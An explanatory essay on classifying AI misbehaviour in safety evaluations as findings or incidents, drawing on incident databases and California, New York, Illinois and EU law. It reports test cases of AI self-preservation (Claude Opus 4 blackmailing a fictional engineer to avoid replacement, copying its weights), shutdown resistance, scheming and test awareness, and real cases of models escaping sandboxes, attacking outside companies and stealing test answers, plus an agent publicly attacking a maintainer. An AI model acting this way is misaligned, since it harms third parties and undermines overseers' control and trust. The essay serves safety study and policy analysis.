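# When misbehaviour in AI testing counts as an incident: containment, consent, reach and declared tests

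## What is decided when test behaviour is called a finding or an incident?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and several governments run institutes that do the same. A safety evaluation is a planned test of what a model can or will do, run by its developer or an outside evaluator. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can break into a computer system. Others measure propensity, meaning whether the model will deceive its operators, sabotage a task or threaten someone if given the chance. Models under test sometimes do things that would count as crimes or serious accidents outside a test, and in a few cases they have done such things to companies that had no part in the test.

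People who record misbehaviour in AI tests have two main labels for it. An evaluation finding is behaviour that evaluators observe in a safety evaluation and report as evidence about the model. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or, on some definitions, to a near miss.

### How a safety evaluation works

Evaluators often switch off protections that ordinary users would meet. Commercial products come with monitoring and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), and developers train the models themselves to refuse harmful requests. Evaluators learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got past it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore runs some evaluations on "helpful-only" versions that lack the harmlessness safeguards, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4 (the safety report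 published with the model). When Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested each other's models in 2025, each relaxed some outside filters that would have kept the tests from finishing, according to Anthropic. Harmful output obtained this way is evidence about capability, but a customer using the released product would have run into the safeguards first.

Propensity tests check whether a model will take a harmful opportunity, so the evaluator has to offer one. Evaluators don't want to offer a real one, so the scenarios are almost always at least partly fictional. In the audits behind Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, a second model, the auditor, wrote the tested model's instructions, played the user and invented the results of any tools the tested model called.

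A fictional test scenario has to be convincing, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic used a filter to keep its scenarios realistic, but 9% of the transcripts still contained clear signs that the model suspected a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Opus 4 using company names like "SocialMedia Co.", and Anthropic noted that such artificial details leave the absolute level of risk uncertain.

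When a model can run programs or use a network, evaluators put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting anything outside. A sandbox can fail in two ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* defines a sandbox escape as a case where the model exploits a flaw to reach systems it should be walled off from. In a misconfiguration, people have set up the environment wrongly and the opening is already there. Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations of pre-release models and found no escapes among those run inside its sandbox tooling. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, none of which compromised an outside system.

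### Hazards and near misses

Two further terms cover events that stop short of harm. The OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries) uses "AI hazard" for an event in which an AI system could plausibly lead to harm but has not. A near miss is an event that could readily have caused harm but did not; the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, uses the term "near harm". An AI agent that wipes a company's customer records has caused an incident. If its command fails only because an employee happened to cut its access a second earlier, the event is a near miss.

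*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and lists the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss as an open problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives "hazard" another meaning, a faulty condition of the system that becomes a precondition for an incident once the system interacts with the outside world. Most evaluation findings are evidence of a hazard in this sense, because they reveal a flaw to the developer before it has had a chance to hurt anyone.

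### The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. In the system card, Anthropic described tests in which it asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails implied that the company would soon take the model offline and replace it with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also used the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before a conversation, to tell the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

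The model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs of the scenario even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models also chose blackmail in a noticeable share of runs, though less often.

Those rates depend heavily on how Anthropic built the scenario. Given a wider choice, Opus 4 strongly preferred legitimate ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The designers removed those options, so the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. The blackmail was therefore elicited behaviour, meaning behaviour that a test is deliberately designed to bring out. The 84% is how often Opus 4 chose blackmail when its only alternative was to accept replacement, so it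 does not estimate how often an office assistant built on the model would blackmail its employer.

*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends contrived tests as a way to establish that a behaviour exists and which framings bring it out, and treats its typical frequency as a separate matter. To get closer to likelihood, the post proposes measuring how long people need to elicit the behaviour. Similarly, Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" but concluded that the model was capable of unethical strategic reasoning under those conditions.

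Anthropic distinguished a finding from an incident when it reported that Opus 4, in another set of tests, occasionally took a fictional opportunity to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to an outside server. The company wrote that it was not acutely concerned, because its security measures would be "more than sufficient to prevent an actual incident of this kind".

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, published in May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the company's agentic misalignment evaluation, with no blackmail. The older Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96% of runs on that evaluation. The system card's figure of 84% comes from an earlier evaluation, so the two figures do not show a trend.

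The perfect scores are stronger evidence for some models than for others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of the same work, reports that Anthropic had trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 and its successors. Haiku 4.5 often stated during the runs that it was in a test, and Anthropic chose not to publish the model's full results on the suite because it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

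The evidence for later models is better because Anthropic did not train them on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that a small set of conversations in which a model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of test-like scenarios 28 times as large. Training on the advice conversations is less likely to teach a model only how to pass the test, but the model could still recognise the test without mentioning it.

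An evaluation finding can therefore go out of date. The 84% figure remains true of Opus 4 in that scenario, but it is a poor guide to how the Claude models of 2026 behave.

### The four tests, applied to this case

Four criteria could determine whether an event in an evaluation is only a finding or also an incident. Each depends on a single fact about the event.

| Test | Question | The Opus 4 blackmail test |
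|---|---|---|
| Containment test | Did the effects stay inside the isolated environment? | Yes. The threats went to a character in a made-up company. |
| Consent test | Had every party affected agreed to take part? | Yes. The only real party was Anthropic, which ran the test. |
| Reach test | Did the model touch real accounts, funds or infrastructure? | No. |
| Declared-test criterion | Had anyone declared the setting to be a test, and to whom? | Yes. Anthropic planned it as a test, ran it as one and published it as one. |

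The behaviour counts as a finding under all four criteria because the engineer, the affair and the company were invented. Nobody could be injured, nobody's consent was missing, and there was no real account to reach. The criteria can give different answers only when an evaluation is partly fictional and partly real, such as a staged hacking exercise in which one of the addresses belongs to a live website.

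Even here, the declared-test criterion leaves open whether the model's own knowledge should count. Anthropic's declaration was to its staff and the readers of the system card, but a model can suspect a test that nobody has declared to it, as Haiku 4.5 did. The answer depends on what the criterion is for. An injured bystander has no reason to care what the model took the setting to be, but it matters a great deal to a researcher trying to interpret the model's behaviour.

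### What depends on the label

Whether test behaviour is called a finding or an incident first affects the developer's legal duties. Sidhu and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The blackmail test did not trigger this requirement.

The label can also affect whether the people affected are notified. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during evaluations, and it notified all the affected parties, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. In the blackmail test, there was nobody to notify. A company that calls a real breach a finding may overlook its duty to notify victims, because findings normally go to readers of technical reports, not to victims.

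The label also affects the statistics. The AI Incident Database holds a copy of HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025), a press report of the Opus 4 test, among its reports of events in the world. Counting every such report as a harm would include a threat to a fictional engineer. Specialists can make the same mistake. Wei and Heim open their paper with a list of "high-profile cases of harm" that includes both a $25.6 million financial scam and models "demonstrated to be capable of blackmail and deception". Their own working definition limits incidents to events that caused or could have caused real-world harm, which excludes the threat to the fictional engineer. Leaving out a real intrusion because it began as an evaluation would make the count too low.

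The choice of label also affects developers' incentives. Wei and Heim observe that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the prospect of fines deters people from volunteering what they know. The same probably holds for evaluations. If every alarming test result counted as an incident against the company that published it, companies would have a reason to run gentler tests or publish less. But if a company could call any harm a finding because it happened during a test, the people harmed would lose the protection that incident rules are meant to provide.

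Public trust is harder to measure, but headlines illustrate the problem. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* is about a fictional engineer in a test, but readers learn this only from the article itself. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concerns real victims. Someone who sees only the headlines could easily think the first event was more serious. Some later coverage has been more careful. When The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported a simulation in which Claude coached an employee in whistleblowing, it included Anthropic's statement that these were not real incidents.

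### What happened to whom, and what it shows about the model

Much of the confusion comes from using one label to describe both the harm an event caused to people or organisations and what it shows about the model. The blackmail test harmed nobody, but its results were serious enough for Anthropic to revise its safety training. Conversely, a model that carries out a badly worded instruction exactly as written may destroy valuable data without researchers learning anything new.

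In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe simulated cases of models covertly altering code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching people to disclose confidential information. They call these early warning signs rather than real-world incidents. They also describe an event outside any test, in which a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected a code contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to force him to reverse the decision. This clearly resembles the blackmail test, except that the target was a real person.

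Lynch and colleagues argue that how much a simulated result should change one's view of deployment risk depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves in the test as it would outside it. They also warn that their rates are rough because they were looking for failures. These points concern the strength of the evidence about the model, not whether anyone was hurt.

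A single event can be both a finding and an incident. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that three of its models, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had been involved in real-world incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The Next Web reported that the instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. These were incidents for the organisations whose systems the models attacked, regardless of what the transcripts showed about the models.

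The same transcripts are also evidence about how the models behave. The models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, so the attacks did not come from a helpful-only version. However, the models were falsely told that the target was simulated, and attacking a target described that way is weaker evidence of willingness to do harm than knowingly attacking a real company.

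## How do incident databases treat behaviour seen only in tests?

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database are public collections that gather and sort reports of AI harm from around the world. Both put simulated misbehaviour, such as the Opus 4 blackmail test, in a category below incidents because nobody was harmed. Neither has a rule specifically for safety evaluations.

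### The OECD's definitions

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
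- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has the same definition, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The wording draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. Experts and policymakers deliberated over it for more than 18 months, according to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*.

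In clarifying the definitions, Perset and Aranda point out that developing a system can cause harm before anyone deploys it widely, such as when a developer trains a model on proprietary information in breach of copyright. Testing is part of development, so harm to an outsider during an evaluation would be an incident even if the model had no customers yet. Perset and Aranda also define harm broadly, counting psychological harm as harm to health and an organisation's financial or reputational losses as harm to property.

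Hazards can arise at any stage of a system's life, including design and training, and near misses also count. The definition of a hazard sets no minimum probability or time limit, so almost any alarming test result can qualify if someone can describe a believable way the behaviour could lead to a real injury.

### What the OECD's monitor does with test results

The monitor follows reputable news media and groups articles about the same event into one entry. Software labels each entry and writes a summary and a reason for the label, which the monitor publishes with the mark "AI generated". A notice warns readers not to report the contents as the official views of the OECD or its member countries. The labels therefore show how a program applies the OECD's definitions and are not OECD rulings on simulated behaviour.

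The OECD's May 2025 entry, *AI Models Defy Shutdown*, combines the Opus 4 blackmail test with experiments in which models, including OpenAI's o3, ignored commands to shut down. The monitor labelled it a hazard, with the published reason that refusing shutdown and threatening people could plausibly lead to harm, but no direct harm had yet occurred.

Neither the summary nor the reason mentions that the engineer was fictional. The summary attributes the results to "research experiments" but describes the blackmail threats as made "against engineers". The entry also lists workers as the affected group and psychological and reputational harm among the harm types, although the test affected no actual worker.

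In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that advanced models could deliberately deceive people and hide their goals during safety tests, which the researchers call "scheming". The OECD labels its entry on the findings, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models*, a hazard because there was a credible risk of future harm but no report of actual harm.

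The monitor also labels each article within an entry, and its labels for this entry were inconsistent. It labelled most of the articles hazards and several "complementary information", its category for useful context that does not describe a specific incident or hazard. Yahoo! Finance, TechCrunch and RocketNews all ran a piece headlined "OpenAI's research on AI models deliberately lying is wild", but the monitor labelled TechCrunch's version a hazard and the other two complementary information.

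The program labelled one article, from MediaNama, an incident. Its published reason was that the harms were "not hypothetical but already demonstrated", and it also cited damage to trust in AI systems, with possible effects on health, finance and legal outcomes. But the tests had demonstrated only deception, and none of those effects had happened. The program had treated evidence of a behaviour as evidence of the damage the behaviour might cause. The label for the whole entry was still sensible, but a single article's label is weak evidence.

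In April 2026 the OECD's monitor again classified an entry as a "hazard", this one titled *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors*. Anthropic's researchers had found emotion-like internal states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influenced its behaviour and led to blackmail, deception and cheating in high-pressure simulations. The stated reason for the classification was that the model could plausibly cause harm "if deployed or misused". Anthropic had already released Sonnet 4.5 to the public, but the reported misbehaviour had all taken place in simulations.

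It is not obvious what the hazard is in these three cases. The Opus 4 test itself could not have injured anyone, but the model's tendency to make such threats could plausibly lead to harm if someone gave it access to a real company's email. That tendency can count as a hazard under Perset and Aranda's definition, which includes elements of a system's design and training. On that reading, the test is how people discovered the hazard. The monitor gives a simulated threat the same label as a near miss in which a real person escaped injury by luck.

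### Why the AI Incident Database has a category for issues

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, who work from press articles and other third-party reports. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the database then held more than 750 incidents, supported by more than 3,000 reports.

When the AI Incident Database opened in November 2020, editors could only record a report as an incident or leave it out. Two years later, they had a backlog of reports that described a plausible danger but no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second category, called issues, for these reports. It defined an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" and an issue as an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".

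McGregor and colleagues took the idea of a category that doesn't presume an incident partly from computer security. A public catalogue there lists known software vulnerabilities separately from events in which someone's data is exposed, so a faulty program can be fixed before a leak. They also drew on aviation, where US rules require operators to report accidents but mostly leave the reporting of lesser incidents voluntary. They also considered what would happen if governments penalised companies for failing to disclose AI incidents. The category would then encourage a company to disclose first and settle the classification later.

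Their main example was facial recognition already in use at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The database had received at least nine reports about it, but editors had no documented case of the system misidentifying someone. They could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy, or waited for a known error. Filing the reports as issues would keep them in the database in the meantime.

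The issue category covers both the checkpoint reports and the simulated blackmail attempt in the Opus 4 test, although they need different responses. Real people pass in front of the checkpoint cameras, and some may already have been harmed without anyone recording it, so those reports need a search for victims. There was nobody to harm in the Opus 4 test, and the response it needs is a fix to the model.

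The two organisations were in contact while developing their definitions. McGregor and colleagues say the OECD's work greatly influenced their paper, and Perset and Aranda thank McGregor for his feedback on theirs.

### The database's current rules

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, published the current rules on 1 October 2026. They keep the split between incidents and issues, and specify that an incident involves harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Before creating an incident record, an editor has to answer five questions:

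1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events, rather than a general risk or trend?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system was involved, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the AI system help to produce the harmful event?
4. Was there harm or credible near harm to an identifiable person, property interest, institution or social system, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
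5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The Opus 4 test would pass on most of these questions. Anthropic identified the model, described the scenario and published the results. An editor might hesitate over the first question because a blackmail rate summarises many runs, not one occurrence, but the runs form a traceable series. The case fails on the fourth question because the only person threatened was fictional.

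Atherton and McGregor also list types of source that editors should normally exclude from the incident collection, two of which are relevant to evaluations. One is benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations that "remain inside testing or private drafting" and have no consequential use. The other is proof-of-concept security demonstrations that cause no harm through exploitation and no credible near harm outside the demonstration.

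These exclusions are "presumptions rather than absolute prohibitions", so a source can still qualify if it documents a concrete event that meets the tests for causation and harm. Simulated blackmail doesn't clearly fall under either exclusion, because it is neither a model error in the usual sense nor a security demonstration. An editor would probably still leave it out because of the fourth question.

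The guide's later chapters apply the same reasoning to particular subjects. A deceptive image made in a laboratory demonstration is usually an issue, and it becomes an incident when someone uses it to defraud investors or mislead voters. An invented legal citation is normally a product error or an issue while it is in a private draft, and it becomes an incident once a lawyer files it in court. A report of a security vulnerability is generally an issue until attackers exploit the vulnerability or a real target comes close to harm.

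None of the guide's rules mentions safety evaluations by name. Atherton and McGregor's criteria also don't include whether the people affected agreed to a test, or whether anyone declared the setting to be one. They advise editors dealing with AI agents to look for problems such as unauthorised action and disclosure of private information, and this advice applies equally to tests and commercial products.

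### How the database filed the Opus 4 test

The database lists the HuffPost article on the Opus 4 test as Report 5267, with no incident number. A report is a source document, while an incident is the editors' own record of an event, so the database does not record the blackmail as an incident.

The list of new incidents supports this. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) covers more than eighty incident records that editors added in April and May 2025, when Anthropic published the test. None of Incidents 1008 to 1084 concerns the blackmail. The current guide came out more than a year later, so its exclusions can't explain the omission, but the 2022 definitions also exclude the test.

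The same list has no general exemption for research. Incident 1043 concerns a study on the forum site Reddit, which researchers from the University of Zurich reportedly carried out without authorisation, using AI and invented identities. Although it was an experiment, it took place on a real forum among people who hadn't signed up for it.

Safety evaluations can produce incident records. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, groups 11 new records under agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and notes that the group includes "adversarial and evaluation contexts". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* concerns an Anthropic cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 reportedly reached a real company's systems.

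### Where the four tests appear in this reasoning

Both schemes depend on whether harm occurred. This criterion is closest to the reach test, because a model usually has to reach something real to hurt anyone, but the two can give different results. Suppose a model under test logs in to a stranger's server but reads and changes nothing. It has reached real infrastructure, yet under the OECD's definition the event would be an incident only if the login itself broke a law protecting someone's rights or led to some other listed harm. Otherwise it would probably be a hazard. Atherton and McGregor treat actual unauthorised access as enough to turn a vulnerability into an incident, so their editors would have a stronger case for recording it.

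Both schemes use containment as evidence that no harm occurred. The database's exclusion for errors that "remain inside testing" is close to the containment test, but it also requires that the errors have no consequential use. A model that escaped its sandbox and then did nothing would fail the containment test, but it wouldn't be an incident in the database unless someone came close to being harmed. The OECD monitor's reasons similarly combine "controlled tests" and "lab settings" with the absence of reported harm.

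Consent matters where an incident depends on a breach of law or on unauthorised access. Whether training on someone's work infringes copyright can depend on whether the owner gave permission, and whether access to a server is unauthorised depends on what its owner allowed. Neither scheme has a general criterion for whether the people affected agreed to take part in a test. A person who volunteered for an experiment and suffered psychological harm in it could still appear in either collection as the victim of an incident.

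Declaring a test has the least influence on whether an event counts as an incident. The OECD's definition covers the development of AI systems and has no exemption for events that a developer calls tests. The closest parallel in the AI Incident Database is its treatment of satire. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude an obvious parody that its maker has labelled as AI-generated, because the source doesn't establish deception or harm. The label matters because it reaches the people the parody might otherwise fool. By the same reasoning, declaring an evaluation to be a test would matter if the declaration were made to the party at risk. Telling the model or the readers of a system card doesn't inform a company that is unaware its server is part of the test.

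### Inconsistent definitions

As of July 2025, Wei and Heim found no consensus on what "AI incident" means, and they do not present their own working definition as definitive. In their 2026 review, Sidhu and colleagues divide existing definitions into two groups. The OECD and most policy documents require actual harm, while other definitions, including the AI Incident Database's, also cover events that could have caused harm.

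A 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase for mandatory reporting, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, builds on the OECD's definition but also uses "AI incident" for near misses, which the OECD classes as hazards. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, counts sudden events that become public, take the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", and cause or potentially cause harm. Most published test results would probably be excluded, even though the definition covers potential harm, because a planned simulation is hardly an emergency.

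The OECD's and the AI Incident Database's definitions differ more on near misses than on pure simulation. Near misses are hazards under the OECD's definition and incidents under the AI Incident Database's, so combining the two collections or comparing their totals would mix different kinds of event. Neither definition counts simulated blackmail as an incident, and they differ mostly on whether to call it a hazard or an issue.

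Sidhu and colleagues describe incidents mainly as failures after deployment that earlier safety assessments didn't anticipate, and they leave testing out of their discussion of monitoring. This works when evaluations stay within a fictional scenario, but a company that monitored only its released products could miss an attack on an outside organisation during a pre-release test. The OECD's definition avoids this gap by including development.

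Sidhu and colleagues consider inconsistent definitions a more serious problem than inconsistent taxonomies, the schemes for sorting incidents by cause or type of harm. They reason that a legal definition determines what a company has to report and what it may be liable for, while different taxonomies can answer different questions about the same event.

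## How do laws separate a test from a reportable incident?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require developers of the most advanced AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority. The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in nearly identical words, while the EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". The state laws mention evaluations in only one narrow exemption, and most test breaches fall outside these laws because nobody is injured. The EU law excludes most testing before release. The developer of a very capable model may still have to report a breach, but lawyers dispute how far that duty extends.

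### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its reporting duty applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not the model is on sale. The state's reporting form must include whether an incident involved internal use.

A critical safety incident is any one of four things, which lawyers would call the limbs of the definition:

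- The weights limb covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, if death or bodily injury results.
- The catastrophe limb covers harm that results when a "catastrophic risk" materialises.
- The control limb covers loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- The deception limb covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

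SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A model that escapes from a test and attacks a company meets the conduct requirement, but the harm it causes will usually be far below the threshold.

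A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to the Office can be brief, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description of the incident and whether it involved internal use.

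Developers disclose evaluation findings to the state and the public separately from incident reports. Under SB 53, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model, which it can do in a system card. It must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Giving a model to an outside evaluator doesn't count as release, so a pre-release test doesn't trigger the duty to publish.

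### What the exemption for evaluations covers

Suppose an evaluator builds a scenario in which a model can switch off a monitoring program and then lie to its developer about it. If the model does so, the exemption makes this an evaluation finding, and the 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply. Without the exemption, a developer could have to file an incident report each time a deception test revealed a dangerous model.

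The exemption appears only in the deception limb. If a model under test escapes control and someone is hurt, the control limb applies whatever the evaluation was for. Even within the deception limb, "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, and a test of hacking ability has a different purpose. The exemption therefore would not cover a model that hid its activity from its developer's monitors during a hacking test, although the developer would have to report it only if the other conditions were also met.

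It is less clear whether the exemption applies when a deception test goes further than its designers intended. For example, a model might ignore the fake monitor in the scenario and disable the developer's real one. This would happen during a deception test, so the phrase "in the context of" an evaluation favours exempting it. Critics could reply that the designers only meant to bring out deception of a staged target. SB 53 defines neither "evaluation" nor "deceptive techniques", so the text alone doesn't settle the question.

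The exemption has already caused disagreement. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, the models got out of their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena (2026) disagree in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, arguing that OpenAI designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skills on a specific task in a controlled environment and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company.

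The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena on this point. KQED described the law as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out the deception limb. Both accounts still conclude that OpenAI may have had no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena base this on the limb's other conditions. They argue that the models may not have deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense, since they may just have used every available means of solving the task. The breach also caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, which makes it hard to show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

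The reason for the conclusion matters for future cases. If KQED is right, a break-in during a hacking evaluation is exempt even if the model lied to its developer throughout, but if Arnold and Llerena are right, it could be reportable given strong enough evidence of deception and catastrophic risk.

The Opus 4 blackmail test meets none of the four criteria, even without the exemption, because it neither injured anyone nor subverted Anthropic's controls or monitoring.

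### New York and Illinois

New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amended version on 27 March 2026, according to a legal alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original article and brought key definitions into line with California's. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident in the same four parts as California's law, including the exemption for evaluations designed to elicit deception.

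So does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The main differences are in the reporting rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
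| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one did | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
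| Can the public request the report? | No | No | No |

After a test breach, a developer often has to piece together what happened from thousands of pages of transcripts. Under the "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois, the 72 hours for reporting can start before it has finished. The shorter deadline doesn't widen the definition of an incident, so a breach that fits none of the four categories still doesn't have to be reported.

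New York and Illinois also exclude a fall in a company's share value from property damage, so a hacked company's share losses wouldn't count toward the $1 billion threshold. In both states, a large developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It also exempts Empire AI, a New York research consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

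### The EU AI Act and testing before release

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models companies build them on. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model from the Act until a company places it on the market or puts it into service. This work must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions.

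The Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data and check whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For example, a company might try out recruitment software on real job applicants.

Article 60 of the Act's 2024 text sets rules for such trials of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include certain systems used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. The company must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and get its approval, though the authority's silence can count as approval in some circumstances. A trial can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions.

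Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent beforehand. The company must explain the trial's purpose and duration, any inconvenience it may cause, their right to withdraw, and how to ask for the AI system's decisions to be reversed or ignored. Article 60 makes an exception for law enforcement where asking for consent would prevent the test from taking place. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it to the national authority and fix the problem immediately, or else suspend or end the trial.

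Among the laws here, these rules come closest to using consent to separate acceptable tests from unacceptable ones. They protect people who take part in a planned trial of a high-risk system, such as a recruitment or credit-scoring product. An ordinary hacking evaluation isn't such a trial, and the rules don't deal with the owner of a server that a general-purpose model enters by accident.

It is therefore unclear whether Article 2(8), which excludes pre-release testing from the Act, covers an accidental breach. The model has acted in the real world, but the developer never set out to run a real-world trial as the Act defines it. The developer could argue that the breach was still part of its pre-release testing. A regulator could reply that the exclusion is meant for work confined to the developer's own environment and is no longer justified once the model is attacking outsiders.

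### Serious incidents and general-purpose models

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
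- serious harm to property or the environment

The list resembles the OECD's definition of an AI incident, but three of the outcomes have to be serious. The rights outcome doesn't have to be serious or involve physical injury or financial loss. A breach of data-protection law could therefore make an event reportable in the EU even if the event fell far short of California's definition. Article 3(49) doesn't exempt evaluations, but it doesn't cover near misses.

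Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. Their providers must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information, including possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. They must also assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. This duty is hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Article 2(8), under which nothing that happens before release would concern the AI Office. Another difficulty is that Article 3(49) defines "serious incident" in terms of AI systems, while Article 55 regulates models.

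Article 73 separately requires incident reports to national authorities for high-risk systems already on the market. Most safety evaluations of general-purpose models would fall under Article 55, if they fall under the Act at all.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. Its chapter on safety and security sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office, counted from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

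- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations

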